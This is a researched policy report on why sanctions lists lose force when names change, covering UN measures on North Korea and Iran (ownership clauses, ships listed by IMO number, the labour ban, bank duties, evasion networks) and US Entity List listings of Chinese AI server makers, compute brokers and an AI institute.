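Companies can change names faster than the sanctions committees correct their lists, so the Security Council has also written rules that apply to parties the lists do not name. Some extend the sanctions on a listed company to its subsidiaries and agents. Others ban an activity, such as employing North Koreans abroad. An official applying these rules has to find out facts such as who owns a firm or where a worker comes from, instead of matching a name.

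### Subsidiaries and agents

The asset freeze has always covered more than the listed party itself, and the Council widened the wording over time.

| Resolution | Country | Who the freeze covers besides the listed party |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | North Korea | Those "acting on their behalf or at their direction" |
| 1929 (2010) | Iran | The same agents, and entities "owned or controlled by them, including through illicit means" |
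| 2094 (2013) | North Korea | As in Resolution 1929, for new and earlier listings alike |

Resolution 1718 froze assets that a listed party owned or controlled "directly or indirectly", so a government could treat a subsidiary's money as its parent's. Resolution 2094 later made that interpretation unnecessary by applying the freeze to the subsidiaries of listed North Korean companies themselves, which also bars anyone from paying them or sending them goods.

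Applying the clause requires establishing how two firms are related. A share register may show who owns a firm, but evidence of control, or of acting for someone else, lies mainly in instructions and payments that outsiders rarely see. None of the three resolutions defines control or sets a percentage for ownership, so governments have supplied their own tests. The US Treasury applies its freezes to any firm in which listed parties together hold 50 per cent or more, whoever runs it. Britain requires more than 50 per cent, but also covers a firm that a listed party controls by other means, such as appointing most of the board. If a listed company held 40 per cent of a trading firm and appointed most of its directors, the British test would cover the firm but the American one would not.

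*S.R.O. NO 805(i) /2020* (2020), a Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs order that implements the North Korea sanctions, broadly defines the property to be frozen, including property that a listed party owns jointly with others and any funds that the property generates.

Banks found the wording hard to apply. A banking association told the Iran panel that its members doubted the authorities could answer enquiries and licence requests in time (UN Panel of Experts, 2012). Many of those authorities were themselves struggling with imprecise phrases such as "acting on their behalf". A bank that suspected a customer of working for a listed firm could therefore ask its regulator and get no prompt or definite answer.

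Some listed parties have so many subsidiaries that most are covered only by the clause. The Council listed Khatam al-Anbiya Construction Headquarters, the construction arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, together with 14 related entities. One estimate cited by the panel gave it more than 800 subsidiaries, which would leave hundreds that the list did not name. Governments told the panel that they had difficulty identifying which transactions involved the Guards, partly because they knew too little about how the organization was structured.

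The clause also extends a freeze only from a listed party to its subsidiaries and agents, not to its parent. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) republished the UN entries on Iran after UN sanctions returned in 2025. According to OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025), Irano Hind, IRISL Benelux and South Shipping Line Iran were listed because they belonged to IRISL, the Iranian national shipping line, or acted for it. First East Export Bank in Malaysia was listed for the same kind of connection with its parent, Bank Mellat, which, according to the entry, had handled hundreds of millions of dollars for Iran's nuclear, missile and defence entities. Neither IRISL nor Bank Mellat is on the UN list, so the freeze on First East does not extend to its parent, although the parent's conduct is the reason for it.

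The Council could have listed offices instead of people. It seems to have chosen several Revolutionary Guards commanders because of their posts, but it listed them by name. By 2012, six of the seven posts the panel checked had new holders. In October 2025, OFSI's notice still described Mohammad Hejazi as commander of the Basij militia, a post he had left by 2012, and Qasem Soleimani as commander of the Qods Force, more than five years after an American drone strike killed him. A rule covering whoever held each post would not have needed updating, but it would have frozen each new commander's property before anyone had looked at what he had done.

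### Reporting and vigilance

Resolution 1929 asked for reports of IRISL's renamed ships and transferred business, and the request also covered the cargo division of Iran Air, the national airline. The European Union went further and required its members to pass on any information they had about transfers meant to evade the sanctions.

A duty to report changes to a ship works only if the government that learns of a change is willing to report it. The government most likely to know is the one whose registry accepted the ship, and a report would draw attention to that registry. The Iran panel had to rely largely on commercial data for its figures on IRISL. It asked the committee to remind states of their duty to report, and said it would welcome information from countries that had registered IRISL ships.

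The committee also received few reports about North Korea, according to its annual report (UN Security Council, 2016). It received 73 reports on how states were carrying out Resolution 2270 of March 2016, though the UN has 193 members. It also received 18 reports of alleged violations, but 15 were letters about nuclear tests and missile launches, which were public knowledge, and only three concerned intercepted shipments.

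Resolution 1929 requires firms to be vigilant when dealing with IRISL and other Iranian entities, including those of the Revolutionary Guards. The panel found no common understanding of what vigilance meant. Some governments supervised Iranian business closely, while others only supervised business in general. Some required advance notice or approval for transfers above a set amount, and one licensed every non-personal transaction case by case. An Iranian payment that needed a licence in one country might therefore go through unexamined in another, and both governments could report that they were complying.

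The duty also applies only if a firm has information that gives it reasonable grounds for suspicion. A firm that asks its customers few questions will have little of it, so the condition may reward firms for not asking. The committee's notice on financial measures, published by the UN Security Council, extends vigilance to agents and subsidiaries, using the same undefined phrases as the freeze.

### Ships listed by number

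A government can also list a ship by its permanent IMO number instead of relying on its name. The US Treasury did this for IRISL before the UN did it for anyone. When the Treasury blacklisted the line in 2008, it published the names and IMO numbers of 123 ships, according to Iran Watch. But it told banks to reject payments that mentioned a banned ship's name, and IRISL responded by renaming its ships.

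The US Treasury's *Summary of Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL) Vessels* (2010) shows that 71 ships had changed names at least once by 16 June 2010. The Treasury used the ships' IMO numbers to match old names with new ones. Number 9051648, for example, was the Iran Brightness, then the Brightness and then the Marigold. Before the update, a bank clerk who saw only the name Marigold on a payment could not have linked it to the Iran Brightness. If all 71 ships were among the original 123, then 58 per cent of the listed names had gone out of date in 21 months. That is a rate of about 0.5 a year, which matches the lower of the two rates calculated earlier from the UN panel's figures for the share of ships with "Iran" in their names.

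The Security Council listed ships by number in Resolution 2270. It named 31 ships as economic resources that Ocean Maritime Management (OMM), the listed North Korean shipping company, controlled or operated, according to a notice from the insurer Steamship Mutual (2016). The panel had counted 15 ships in OMM's own fleet, so at least 16 of the 31 came from outside it. The resolution also clarified that assets include ships, as the North Korea panel had requested in 2015. The Iran panel had already asked its committee in 2012 to clarify whether states had to seize the ships of listed IRISL companies.

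The EU added IMO details to its own OMM entry on 4 March 2016, two days after the Security Council adopted the resolution. It can copy a UN measure quickly, although it has taken months to make some corrections.

On 21 March the committee decided that OMM did not control four of the 31 ships after all: the JH 86, Jin Tal, Jin Teng and Grand Karo (United Nations, *Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1718 (2006) Removes Names of Four Vessels*, 2016). The committee referred to "new measures" that gave it confidence the company did not operate or control them, but did not describe the measures. The EU then amended its own list to match, in a regulation that cited the committee's decision (European Union, 2016).

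The committee removed the four ships from the list in 19 days, but apparently took eight years to add an alias to OMM's own entry. It can work quickly when all fifteen members agree. The ships' numbers left no doubt about which four the Council meant, but they did not show who controlled them. The mistake or change concerned control, which outsiders still had to judge from other evidence.

Some authorities were unsure how to treat a ship on a list written for people and companies. Taiwan is not a UN member but applies UN sanctions through its own laws. In January 2018 Taiwan's Ministry of Justice (2018) explained to other authorities that the Council had classed the ships in Resolution 2270 as assets, not parties. Taiwan's rules on designated parties therefore did not directly apply to them. The ministry instead asked that banks and certain other businesses report any related transactions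 under the money-laundering law.

A list of hulls does not cover a ship that the company buys or charters later. Other measures described in the Pakistani order partly fill this gap. States must deregister any ship that North Korea owns or operates, and must not register one that another state has deregistered for this reason. They must also bar from their ports any ship they have reasonable grounds to believe a listed party owns or controls. These rules work without a list of ships, but a registry has to know that another country has deregistered a ship. It can easily check this by IMO number if the two registries share their decisions.

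### Bans on whole activities

Most of the financial restrictions on Iran depended on the purpose of the business. For example, Iranian banks could not start new business in other countries if it was related to nuclear or missile work, so enforcing the rule required showing that connection. For North Korea, the Council gradually dropped such conditions. In November 2016 it banned the country from exporting statues, regardless of who made them. It did not list Mansudae, the main exporter, until August 2017. A customs officer applying the statue ban must establish that a statue is North Korean but does not need to know that MOP Group Algeria is a Mansudae affiliate.

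The ban on joint ventures is much broader. Under Resolution 2375 of 11 September 2017, states must prohibit all joint ventures and cooperative entities with North Korean companies or individuals, whether or not these act for the government. Existing ventures had 120 days to close, until 9 January 2018, unless the committee approved them individually. The rule covers NDIC's mining venture and partnerships like the early one between the Singaporean and Pyongyang offices of Pan Systems, and no one has to prove a link to an arms programme. Russia had not investigated a company's venture with a North Korean bank on the grounds that the panel had mentioned no listed entity, and the rule removes that excuse.

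The Council wrote other rules against particular methods in the panel's reports. Pakistan's order includes several of them.

- A state may allow only one bank account on its territory for each North Korean embassy or consulate, and one for each accredited diplomat or consular officer.
- North Korea may not use property in other countries for anything except diplomatic and consular work.
- Companies that provide services like those of a bank count as financial institutions. This covers Daedong Credit Bank's offices in China.

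A single bank can easily check the limit on accounts, but checking it across a country is harder. If a diplomat opens one account at each of two banks, neither will notice unless the government compares their records.

All these bans depend on identifying a party as North Korean, and people can disguise that too. Kim Chol-sam, who represented Daedong in China, passed himself off as South Korean on Hong Kong company papers. A person can also lawfully acquire another nationality. The Iran panel reported that some countries grant citizenship in return for investment, and that applications from Iranians quadrupled between 2010 and 2011 in one of them, which was suspending applications from Iranians living in Iran. North Koreans have far fewer chances to do this, but a ban that depends on nationality would miss anyone who managed it. A company with Chinese owners and a hidden North Korean partner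 would also look lawful until someone discovered the partnership.

### North Korean workers abroad

The labour ban is the clearest example of a rule that needs no list. Resolution 2375 barred states from issuing new work permits to North Koreans without the committee's approval. Resolution 2397 of 22 December 2017 gave states 24 months, until 22 December 2019, to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory. An employer cannot avoid the ban by renaming itself, because the ban depends on the workers' nationality and income.

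Many workers stayed or have arrived since, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's September report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The team, made up of the eleven governments that took over monitoring after the UN panel closed, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries.

| Place | Estimated number of workers |
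|---|---|
| China | 20,000–70,000 |
| Russia, end of 2025 | 15,000–30,000 |
| At least 15 other countries (by subtraction) | 600–1,280 |
| Total | 35,600–101,280 |

China and Russia account for more than 98 per cent of the total at either end of the range. Elsewhere the ban seems to have worked fairly well, or at least the eleven governments can find few remaining workers. China sent home between 10,000 and 20,000 workers from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026.

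According to the report, the Russian government created a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean workers as students, and North Koreans are making military drones in factories at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. A student visa keeps workers out of the work permit figures but does not make their work lawful, because the duty to send people home applies to any North Korean who earns income. The scheme disguises people much as a new name disguises a company, but here the government that should detect the disguise is providing it.

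The estimate combines intelligence from the eleven governments with public sources. The team says it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it used, though it has high confidence in its findings overall. Before publication, it gave 35 countries a chance to reply and included replies that contained substantial new information. Outsiders cannot check the intelligence, and the estimate's upper figure is nearly three times its lower one.

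The team also estimates that the workers earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Dividing the lower sum by the lower number of workers gives about $12,600 each, and the implied wage is higher still because the North Korean authorities take 80 to 90 per cent of wages, not all of them. Yet the report gives an average wage of only $7,500 a year in Russia, where pay is generally higher than in China. Either the low revenue estimate should not be paired with the low estimate of workers, or a minority of highly paid people, such as computer specialists who may earn up to $10,000 a month, bring in much of the money. The revenue estimate therefore deserves more caution than the finding that large numbers of workers remain in China and Russia.

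North Korea called the report illegal but, in the published extracts of its statement, did not deny having workers abroad. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the country's cooperation with others was a legitimate right under treaties and no business of third parties. The ministry also rejected the UN sanctions themselves. The newspaper put the number of workers at "around 100,000", the top of the team's range. The appeal to treaties is a weak legal argument because, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its other agreements. A labour contract between Moscow and Pyongyang therefore does not release Russia from a binding Council decision.

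In practice, nobody can compel Russia or China to comply, since each can veto any Council measure against itself. Under the category ban, enforcement no longer depends on finding the right name, but there is still a disagreement with two governments that know the workers are there. The ban has some use in that dispute because neither government can plausibly blame its failure on an outdated list, and other governments can count the workers without first proving which company sent them.

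### What banks have to look for

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) makes banks partly responsible for detecting evasion. Its 2012 standard on weapons proliferation, Recommendation 7, requires countries to freeze the assets of parties on the UN's proliferation lists without delay, an obligation that still starts from a listed name. In October 2020 the FATF amended Recommendation 1 to require countries, banks and certain other businesses to assess the risk that someone will breach or evade these sanctions. They must also act on what they find, so a bank that only compares names with the list no longer meets the standard.

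A bank can find some evasion in its own records. The small company that forwarded $11 billion from an Iranian bank was moving about $600 million a month. Anyone watching the account could have seen that this was unusual without recognizing any names. It was a good reason to ask who the final recipients were, though it did not prove a violation. A bank can also compare customers' addresses, directors and telephone numbers, as the UN panels did, and it can see payment records that the panels could only request.

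The FATF publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes foreign banks more cautious about them, though it has no power to punish a bank. Pakistan was on one of these lists when it issued its 2020 order, and the order's definition of what to freeze follows the FATF's guidance almost word for word. This suggests that the pressure can change a country's law, but it is not evidence that Pakistani banks find more front companies as a result. The UN committee for Iran had less leverage because it could only encourage states to point their banks to FATF guidance.

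Strict banks can also drive money elsewhere. One state told the Iran panel that hawala, a system in which brokers in different countries pay out money for one another and settle their debts later, had grown in inverse proportion to bank transfers. Another, on Iran's border, reported more barter, and several reported more cash going to Iran from Iranians abroad. These transactions no longer passed through institutions with compliance staff, and it became harder to tell the lawful ones from the unlawful ones.

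### Lawful trade, liability and appeal

Rules that do not name their targets can deter far more business than they prohibit. The Iran panel reported estimates that the Revolutionary Guards controlled between 25 and 40 per cent of Iran's economy. A foreign exporter could not easily tell which customers belonged to the Guards or whether a sale might help the nuclear programme. Many firms withdrew from any business that might have an Iranian connection, even lawful business, to avoid penalties and damage to their reputation. The panel observed that financial institutions were in effect widening the scope of the UN sanctions.

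Charities had similar difficulties. One international humanitarian organization asked the UN how to transfer money out of Iran, and the committee advised it to consult the governments with jurisdiction over its work. Another government, asked a similar question by a humanitarian organization, replied that it could not influence the policies of individual banks. The panel attributed these cases to unilateral sanctions, so they are weak evidence about the effect of UN rules alone. They do show how little a government can do once a bank decides that a type of customer is not worth the risk. Supporters of strict sanctions might reply that front companies lose access to banks too, but the panel had no figures to compare the two effects.

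The ownership clause also creates a liability problem. OFSI's 2025 notice tells British firms to check whether they hold accounts or assets for the parties it names or any entities those parties own or control. Failure to comply may be a criminal offence. The notice does not list the subsidiaries, so each firm has to find them itself. A large bank can pay for ownership databases and investigators, but a small exporter may have only a search engine. Publishing the known subsidiaries would help, but the list would soon go out of date, and some readers would assume it was complete.

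People and companies on the list have few ways to get off it. Under Resolution 1730 of 2006, they can apply to a contact office in the UN secretariat, which passes the request to the governments concerned. The committee decides by consensus, and the request fails if no member supports it. People on the separate UN list for Islamic State and al-Qaida can take their case to an independent ombudsperson, but those on the North Korea and Iran lists cannot. If a bank treats an unlisted firm as a listed company's agent, the committee has no entry to delete, so the firm has to persuade the bank or go to its own government or courts. For Iran, even a listed company's request is unlikely to progress at present, because the committee has no chair to circulate it.

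## What a listing still achieves after the name is dropped

An out-of-date list may still be useful if it leads banks, carriers and insurers to avoid all business with a country, because a company cannot escape that by changing its name. Lawyers call it over-compliance when a firm turns away lawful customers because checking them, or making a mistake, would cost too much. There is good evidence that this happened to Iran in 2011 and 2012, but the UN list probably played only a small part.

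### Carriers, insurers and banks

According to the UN Panel of Experts on Iran, three large container lines suspended or limited shipments through Iranian ports: CMA CGM in September 2011, Hapag-Lloyd in November and Maersk in February 2012. The International Air Transport Association shut two Iranian airlines, including Iran Air, out of the system that airlines and travel agents use to settle payments. Many governments told the panel that their trade with Iran had fallen significantly because it was hard to make payments, find carriers and get marine insurance. Iranian officials said the country's trade had grown. Both could be right if the trade had moved to other countries, though the officials also had an obvious reason to play down the effect of sanctions.

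Some transport firms stayed in the market and added checks. They kept their own blacklists of risky customers, made business partners confirm that a contract had no connection with prohibited work, and scanned all cargo bound for Iran. The scans would still cover the goods of a company that got past the blacklist by changing its name.

One firm's refusal could also make another firm's service less useful. Iranian insurers might cover ships that foreign insurers turned away, but the panel did not know whether international banks would process an Iranian insurer's payment on a claim. A foreign port or cargo owner would have had good reason to doubt such a policy.

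The panel's evidence suggests that the UN list contributed little to any of this. Banks had said that they feared the penalties for breaching unilateral sanctions more than those for breaching the UN's, and unilateral sanctions led the SWIFT payment-messaging network to cut off some Iranian banks. The timing also suggests that the UN was not the main cause, since the container lines withdrew 15 to 20 months after Resolution 1929, the last in which the Council added sanctions on Iran. The Council may have contributed indirectly, because a UN decision makes it easier for governments to justify stricter measures of their own, and the EU blacklisted IRISL only weeks after Resolution 1929. But the United States had blacklisted the company in 2008, so it evidently did not need the UN to act first.

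A carrier that refuses all Iranian cargo does not need to know which Iranian companies are listed, so it would refuse the same cargo whether the entries were correct or ten years old. Such over-compliance is therefore a weak argument for keeping a stale list, although the list does help mark a country as risky. Over-compliance may also hurt honest traders more than weapons buyers, who have a government willing to pay for a way around it.

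The panel had received no reports that Iran had developed significant new payment channels since Resolution 1929. Iran had asked several states how to open banks there but mostly did not follow up, and burdensome legislation seems to have deterred it in one neighbouring state. Yet the small company that forwarded $11 billion from an Iranian bank looks like a significant channel, even if all the money was lawful. The panel noted that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were industrial in scale and needed large, reliable funding, but it had difficulty determining whether such channels paid for them.

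In June 2012 the panel's coordinator told the committee that sanctions were slowing the programmes by raising the cost of certain goods but had not yet compelled Iran to accept a negotiated solution, according to a UN Security Council record. She was judging the sanctions as a whole, including export bans, so her assessment does not show what the list contributed.

### Few frozen assets

Few states had frozen Iranian assets, and weak mechanisms and slow action were only two of the possible reasons. Two states gave the panel a more favourable explanation, saying their business with Iran had already shrunk considerably by the time the UN freezes took effect. Some governments also seemed unsure what a freeze involved, and one asked the panel how other countries dealt with frozen property.

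A government may report no frozen assets whether a listing succeeded or failed. The listed company may have left the country because it expected a freeze, in which case the threat of listing deprived it of a place to bank. It may also have moved its money to a local front company, in which case the government would have reported the same thing. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to trace where the money went before the listing, and the panel had no power to demand bank records.

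Companies sometimes have time to prepare before they are listed, and OMM may have done so. A government that starts looking for assets only after a listing may therefore find none, however good its laws are.

In 2016 the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea blamed weak implementation on a lack of political will, inadequate laws, poor understanding of the resolutions and the low priority given to them. More accurate names on the sanctions list would help with none of these problems. The panel also noted that ten years of tightening sanctions had failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear and missile programmes.

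### The same people behind many companies

A network could lose more than a name to a listing if the same few people run its companies. The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea (2015) wrote that "a limited number of trusted individuals" appeared to be the networks' key nodes. C4ADS, an American non-profit that works from public records, later tried to map the people and companies around North Korea's shipping.

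C4ADS's *In China's Shadow* (2016), written with South Korea's Asan Institute, started from 39 ships that the UN panel or NK News had connected with North Korea. The researchers looked up the ships' owners and managers in a shipping database and found those companies' directors and shareholders in business registers. They then added the other companies these people ran, and those companies' ships. The 39 ships led them to 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies.

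Of the companies, 160 were in Hong Kong, partly because its register was easier to search than any other. Many had almost no substance. Of the Hong Kong companies, 23 per cent had the minimum share capital of one Hong Kong dollar, about 13 US cents, and these companies owned or managed 36 ships. Hong Kong law requires every company to have a secretary, and owners often hire a specialist firm to fill the role. Six such firms acted for 82 of the 160 companies.

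The map is good evidence that company names are a poor guide to who is in charge, but weaker evidence that the whole North Korean network is small. The researchers added a company when it shared a person with one already on the map, so they were bound to find connections and would have missed any network with no link to the first 39 ships. C4ADS also warned that much North Korean trade was lawful and that a company's appearance in its report did not imply wrongdoing.

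*Risky Business* (Thompson 2017), C4ADS's second report, links Fan Mintian to two earlier arms cases. Fan held the safety-management document of the Jie Shun, the ship caught with grenades in 2016.

| Year | Ship | Cargo | Fan's connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | MV Light | Suspected missile parts for Myanmar | Part-owner of Dalian Sea Glory Shipping, which reportedly operated the ship |
| 2013 | Chong Chon Gang | Fighter jets, missiles and ammunition from Cuba | Part-owner of V-Star Ships, to which OMM's agent in Singapore tried to send $41,560 |
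| 2016 | Jie Shun | Rocket-propelled grenades | Holder of the safety-management document |

The UN panel had named Fan in its report of March 2014, more than two years before Egypt seized the Jie Shun. Publicity alone evidently did not keep him out of the business. The MV Light, which turned back to North Korea after a standoff with an American destroyer, was still sailing in early 2016 under the name Victory 3. *A Familiar Story* (2017), 38 North's commentary on the UN panel's report, called such disruptions "usually temporary".

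The payment to V-Star shows that a careful bank can stop a transfer without a listing. OMM's agent, Chinpo Shipping, tried to pay V-Star through the American bank Wells Fargo, which cancelled the payment on 9 July 2013 for "compliance considerations". Panama seized the Chong Chon Gang six days later, and the committee did not list OMM for another year. Two days after the cancellation, Chinpo's staff e-mailed OMM to ask it to send no more instructions for payments involving V-Star or Cuba, "so as to avoid being blacklisted". Fear of being blacklisted made Chinpo more careful about which payments it handled, but it did not ask OMM in that e-mail to take its business elsewhere.

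Chinpo moved more than $40 million through its Bank of China account for North Korean entities. In May 2017 Singapore's High Court upheld Chinpo's conviction for carrying out remittances without a licence but overturned its conviction under the sanctions regulations, because prosecutors had not proved that the money could reasonably have helped North Korea's nuclear programme.

Thompson also used trade records to argue that the network was small enough to disrupt. Only 5,233 Chinese companies traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016, whereas 67,163 exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. The top ten importers of North Korean goods had almost 30 per cent of the market in 2016, and five of that year's top ten exporters had been in the top ten in at least three of the four years. The Peterson Institute for International Economics checked the data against other sources and found only the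 usual discrepancies.

These figures measure reported trade by value, which is a poor guide to weapons procurement. The biggest importers mostly bought coal, but Glocom, the North Korean radio maker, needed only cheap electronic parts. A supplier of such parts would rank very low by revenue, and a front company in the Seychelles would not appear in the Chinese data. Thompson wrote that acting against several key nodes at once could "in theory" bring down the whole overseas system. The headline of Fortune's *North Korea’s Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017) left out that qualification.

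### More capable middlemen

John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT were less hopeful in the study they presented in November 2016, at the event transcribed in Brookings' *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016). They drew mainly on interviews with North Koreans who had managed state trading companies before defecting.

Park had explained the argument in Hong Kong that August, according to Asia Society's *The Sanctions Paradox* (2016). He noted that North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes had improved while sanctions increased. He attributed this to "North Korea, Inc.", his name for the country's network of state trading companies, which had learned to evade sanctions, partly by hiring capable Chinese middlemen.

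Sanctions plausibly attract middlemen with better connections, because buying for North Korea becomes riskier and middlemen can charge more for it. In Park's account, quoted by Thompson, the head of a private Chinese company removes obstacles by "buying the services of local law enforcement officers and politically connected officials", and these people soon become full partners in the network.

But the programmes' progress does not show that sanctions helped them. They could have improved because engineers gained experience or the government spent more, and they might have improved faster without sanctions. Former managers can describe how their companies adapted before they left, but they cannot know what would have happened without sanctions.

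The two sets of findings mostly fit together. C4ADS used registers and trade records to see who was connected with whom, and Park and Walsh used interviews to learn how the traders' methods had changed. If North Korea needs middlemen with large businesses and official protection, there will be few candidates. Thompson and Park differ on what happens when a middleman is removed. Thompson thought that specialists in illicit finance and procurement "cannot be easily replaced", whereas Park's argument suggests that a higher fee would attract a successor. Their research is also not fully independent, since Thompson quotes Park several times and thanks him for his advice.

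### Dandong Hongxiang as a test

The case of Dandong Hongxiang, the Chinese trading firm that made payments for Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, supports both arguments. The United States blacklisted the bank in 2009, and by December of that year it was guaranteeing or financing the firm's sales. The bank could have registered a company if it had only wanted a new name, but it worked through an established firm that recorded about $532 million in trade with North Korea between January 2011 and September 2015. Park and Walsh would expect this, although the bank and the firm may have known each other before the blacklisting.

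Thompson used American court documents to reconstruct how the payments worked. A North Korean organization that wanted foreign goods asked the bank to pay for them. The bank passed the request to Dandong Hongxiang, which had money in China from selling North Korean coal and other goods. Dandong Hongxiang moved the money to one of its front companies, which paid the supplier. The bank and the firm then adjusted matching ledgers, so they did not have to send money out of North Korea. At least 22 companies moved nearly $75 million through the United States this way.

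The arrangement depended on Dandong Hongxiang, so removing it mattered far more than listing another front company. In September 2016 the United States sanctioned the firm, indicted it and sought forfeiture of its money. China also announced an inquiry. The New York Times' *China Announces Inquiry Into Company Trading With North Korea* (2016) appeared on 20 September, a day after C4ADS published its first report, so officials had probably been working on the case already.

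Thompson called the action an ideal example, but he was writing only nine months later and had no figures for the bank's payments before and after it. He also wrote that facilitators often create new webs of shell and front companies once someone uncovers their role. The case is good evidence that a government can close down a large intermediary, but it doesn't show whether North Korea soon found another.

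### When a new registration is not enough

Listing a company with a dollar of capital and a hired secretary costs its owners about as much as registering a new one. They can have a replacement within weeks, and one sale of military radios would probably cover the expense. If the committee lists only companies of this kind, evasion becomes slightly more expensive but the business continues.

Listing a large enterprise in Pyongyang may do it little harm either, if it already does its foreign business through others. A 2014 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which C4ADS cites, found that 84 per cent of UN listings and 91 per cent of American ones were of parties inside North Korea, but 74 per cent of the 161 parties it had identified as involved in evasion were in third countries. The lists therefore mostly named parties that governments abroad had little chance of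 reaching.

A listing does longer-lasting harm to an intermediary with a lawful business to lose. Dandong Hongxiang and its sister companies had hotels, freight businesses and a share in a bank, and their owners could not move all of that to a new company overnight. The American measures put these businesses at risk, but they included criminal charges and forfeiture as well as a listing, and the Chinese authorities also took action. Fan Mintian had appeared in a UN report but faced no comparable measures, and he went on working.

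People are harder to replace than companies because trust and contacts take years to build. A person can change passports but not a date of birth. Kim Song Il, the Green Pine agent convicted in the United States over night-vision equipment, had used at least two Cambodian passports. For a listing to remain effective against an agent like him, the committee needs to record his birth date and every known passport, and the country where he lives has to be willing to act.

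An old name can also help investigators long after screening software stops finding it in new payments. When Egypt seized the Jie Shun, the ship belonged to a Hong Kong company called Vast Win Trading. C4ADS could connect it to Sun Sidong only because the shipping database had kept the name of its former owner, Jieshun Shipping, which had given up the ship two years earlier. Sun's trading firm had sent North Korea $790,000 worth of radio navigation equipment in June 2016, and it shared an e-mail address with Dandong Zhicheng, the largest Chinese importer of North Korean coal. A shared address does not prove collusion, as Thompson acknowledged, but it gave investigators a lead.

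## Naming AI developers and compute brokers: the US experience

No UN sanctions list appears to name a company for its work on AI. The North Korea and Iran lists cover weapons programmes and the evasion of sanctions, so training a model or renting out chips would not in itself be grounds for listing. The closest comparison is the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties to which controlled exports require a licence. It includes makers of AI servers, a Chinese AI research institute and, since November 2026, Megaspeed, a compute broker in Singapore. Compute brokers buy AI chips or data-centre capacity to resell or rent out.

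### How the Entity List works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List, which covered more than 3,400 entities in September 2025, according to the sanctions research firm Kharon. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. A majority can add an entry, but removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote, according to a BIS notice (2024). One department therefore cannot block a listing, whereas any member of a UN sanctions committee can. The unanimity rule probably makes it easier to add a renamed company as a new entry than to add its new name to the old one.

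The committee can list a company that poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, even without finding that the company broke the law. Anyone who then wants to send the company goods covered by US export rules needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. The company keeps its bank accounts and can still buy goods that fall outside the US rules, so an Entity List entry is much narrower than a UN asset freeze.

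BIS sometimes decides that it has linked the wrong names. It lifted export restrictions on one Chinese company and six aliases of another after learning more about how the aliases were related to the listed company, and after all of them promised better compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions lifted for Chinese entities*.

The United States can add a name to its list without another government's vote, but China has influenced the list through trade talks. The Commerce Department added no names between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Reuters had reported in June 2026 that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies it had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with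 Beijing.

### Sugon and Nettrix

Commerce listed the server maker Sugon, also called Dawning Information Industry, in 2019 for building supercomputers used by the Chinese military. Some of its executives then founded another server maker, Nettrix, using Sugon's technology and its business relationships with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*, which cites The New York Times. Commerce listed Nettrix on 25 March 2025, more than five years after Sugon.

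Nettrix resembles Green Pine, which took over many of the activities of the North Korean arms dealer KOMID while KOMID kept operating. Sugon also stayed in business, so Nettrix was not simply Sugon under a new name. Former executives may lawfully found a competitor, and many do. A rule against renaming would not have covered Nettrix, nor would a rule about subsidiaries unless Sugon owned a large stake in it.

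Commerce said it listed Nettrix because the company, along with Suma Technology and Suma-USI Electronics, had helped develop Chinese exascale supercomputers and had provided manufacturing capabilities to Sugon, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report, *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export restrictions list*. (An exascale machine can do at least a billion billion calculations per second.) The firms also supplied Sugon with Intel and Nvidia hardware and Microsoft software, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. If so, Sugon could still get American products after its own listing through companies that were free to buy them.

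### Inspur's subsidiaries

When the US Commerce Department listed Inspur Group, the largest Chinese server maker, in 2023, an entry covered only the company it named. Inspur's legally separate subsidiaries could therefore still receive American goods, and the group did not need to set up a new company to keep buying. At first, suppliers were unsure whether they had to stop selling to the subsidiaries, and Nvidia and AMD executives faced questions about their dealings with Inspur. Intel and IBM resumed business with the subsidiaries soon afterwards, according to TechRepublic.

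One subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, moved its registered address to about two kilometres from its parent. TechRepublic calls this a possible attempt to get around the restrictions. The move may have been meant to make the two companies look less connected, but it did not change who owned the subsidiary.

BIS closed this gap on 25 March 2025 by listing six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, for contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) includes them among 12 companies and institutes, and its *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) gives a total of 80 additions announced that day. The subsidiaries had been able to buy from American suppliers for between one and a little over two years after the group's listing.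 Reuters could not establish whether Nvidia and AMD had sold to them in that time, and Nvidia declined to comment.

### A listed AI developer

The same rule named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that the committee judged both to have developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. BAAI said it was shocked by the decision and that it had no factual basis.

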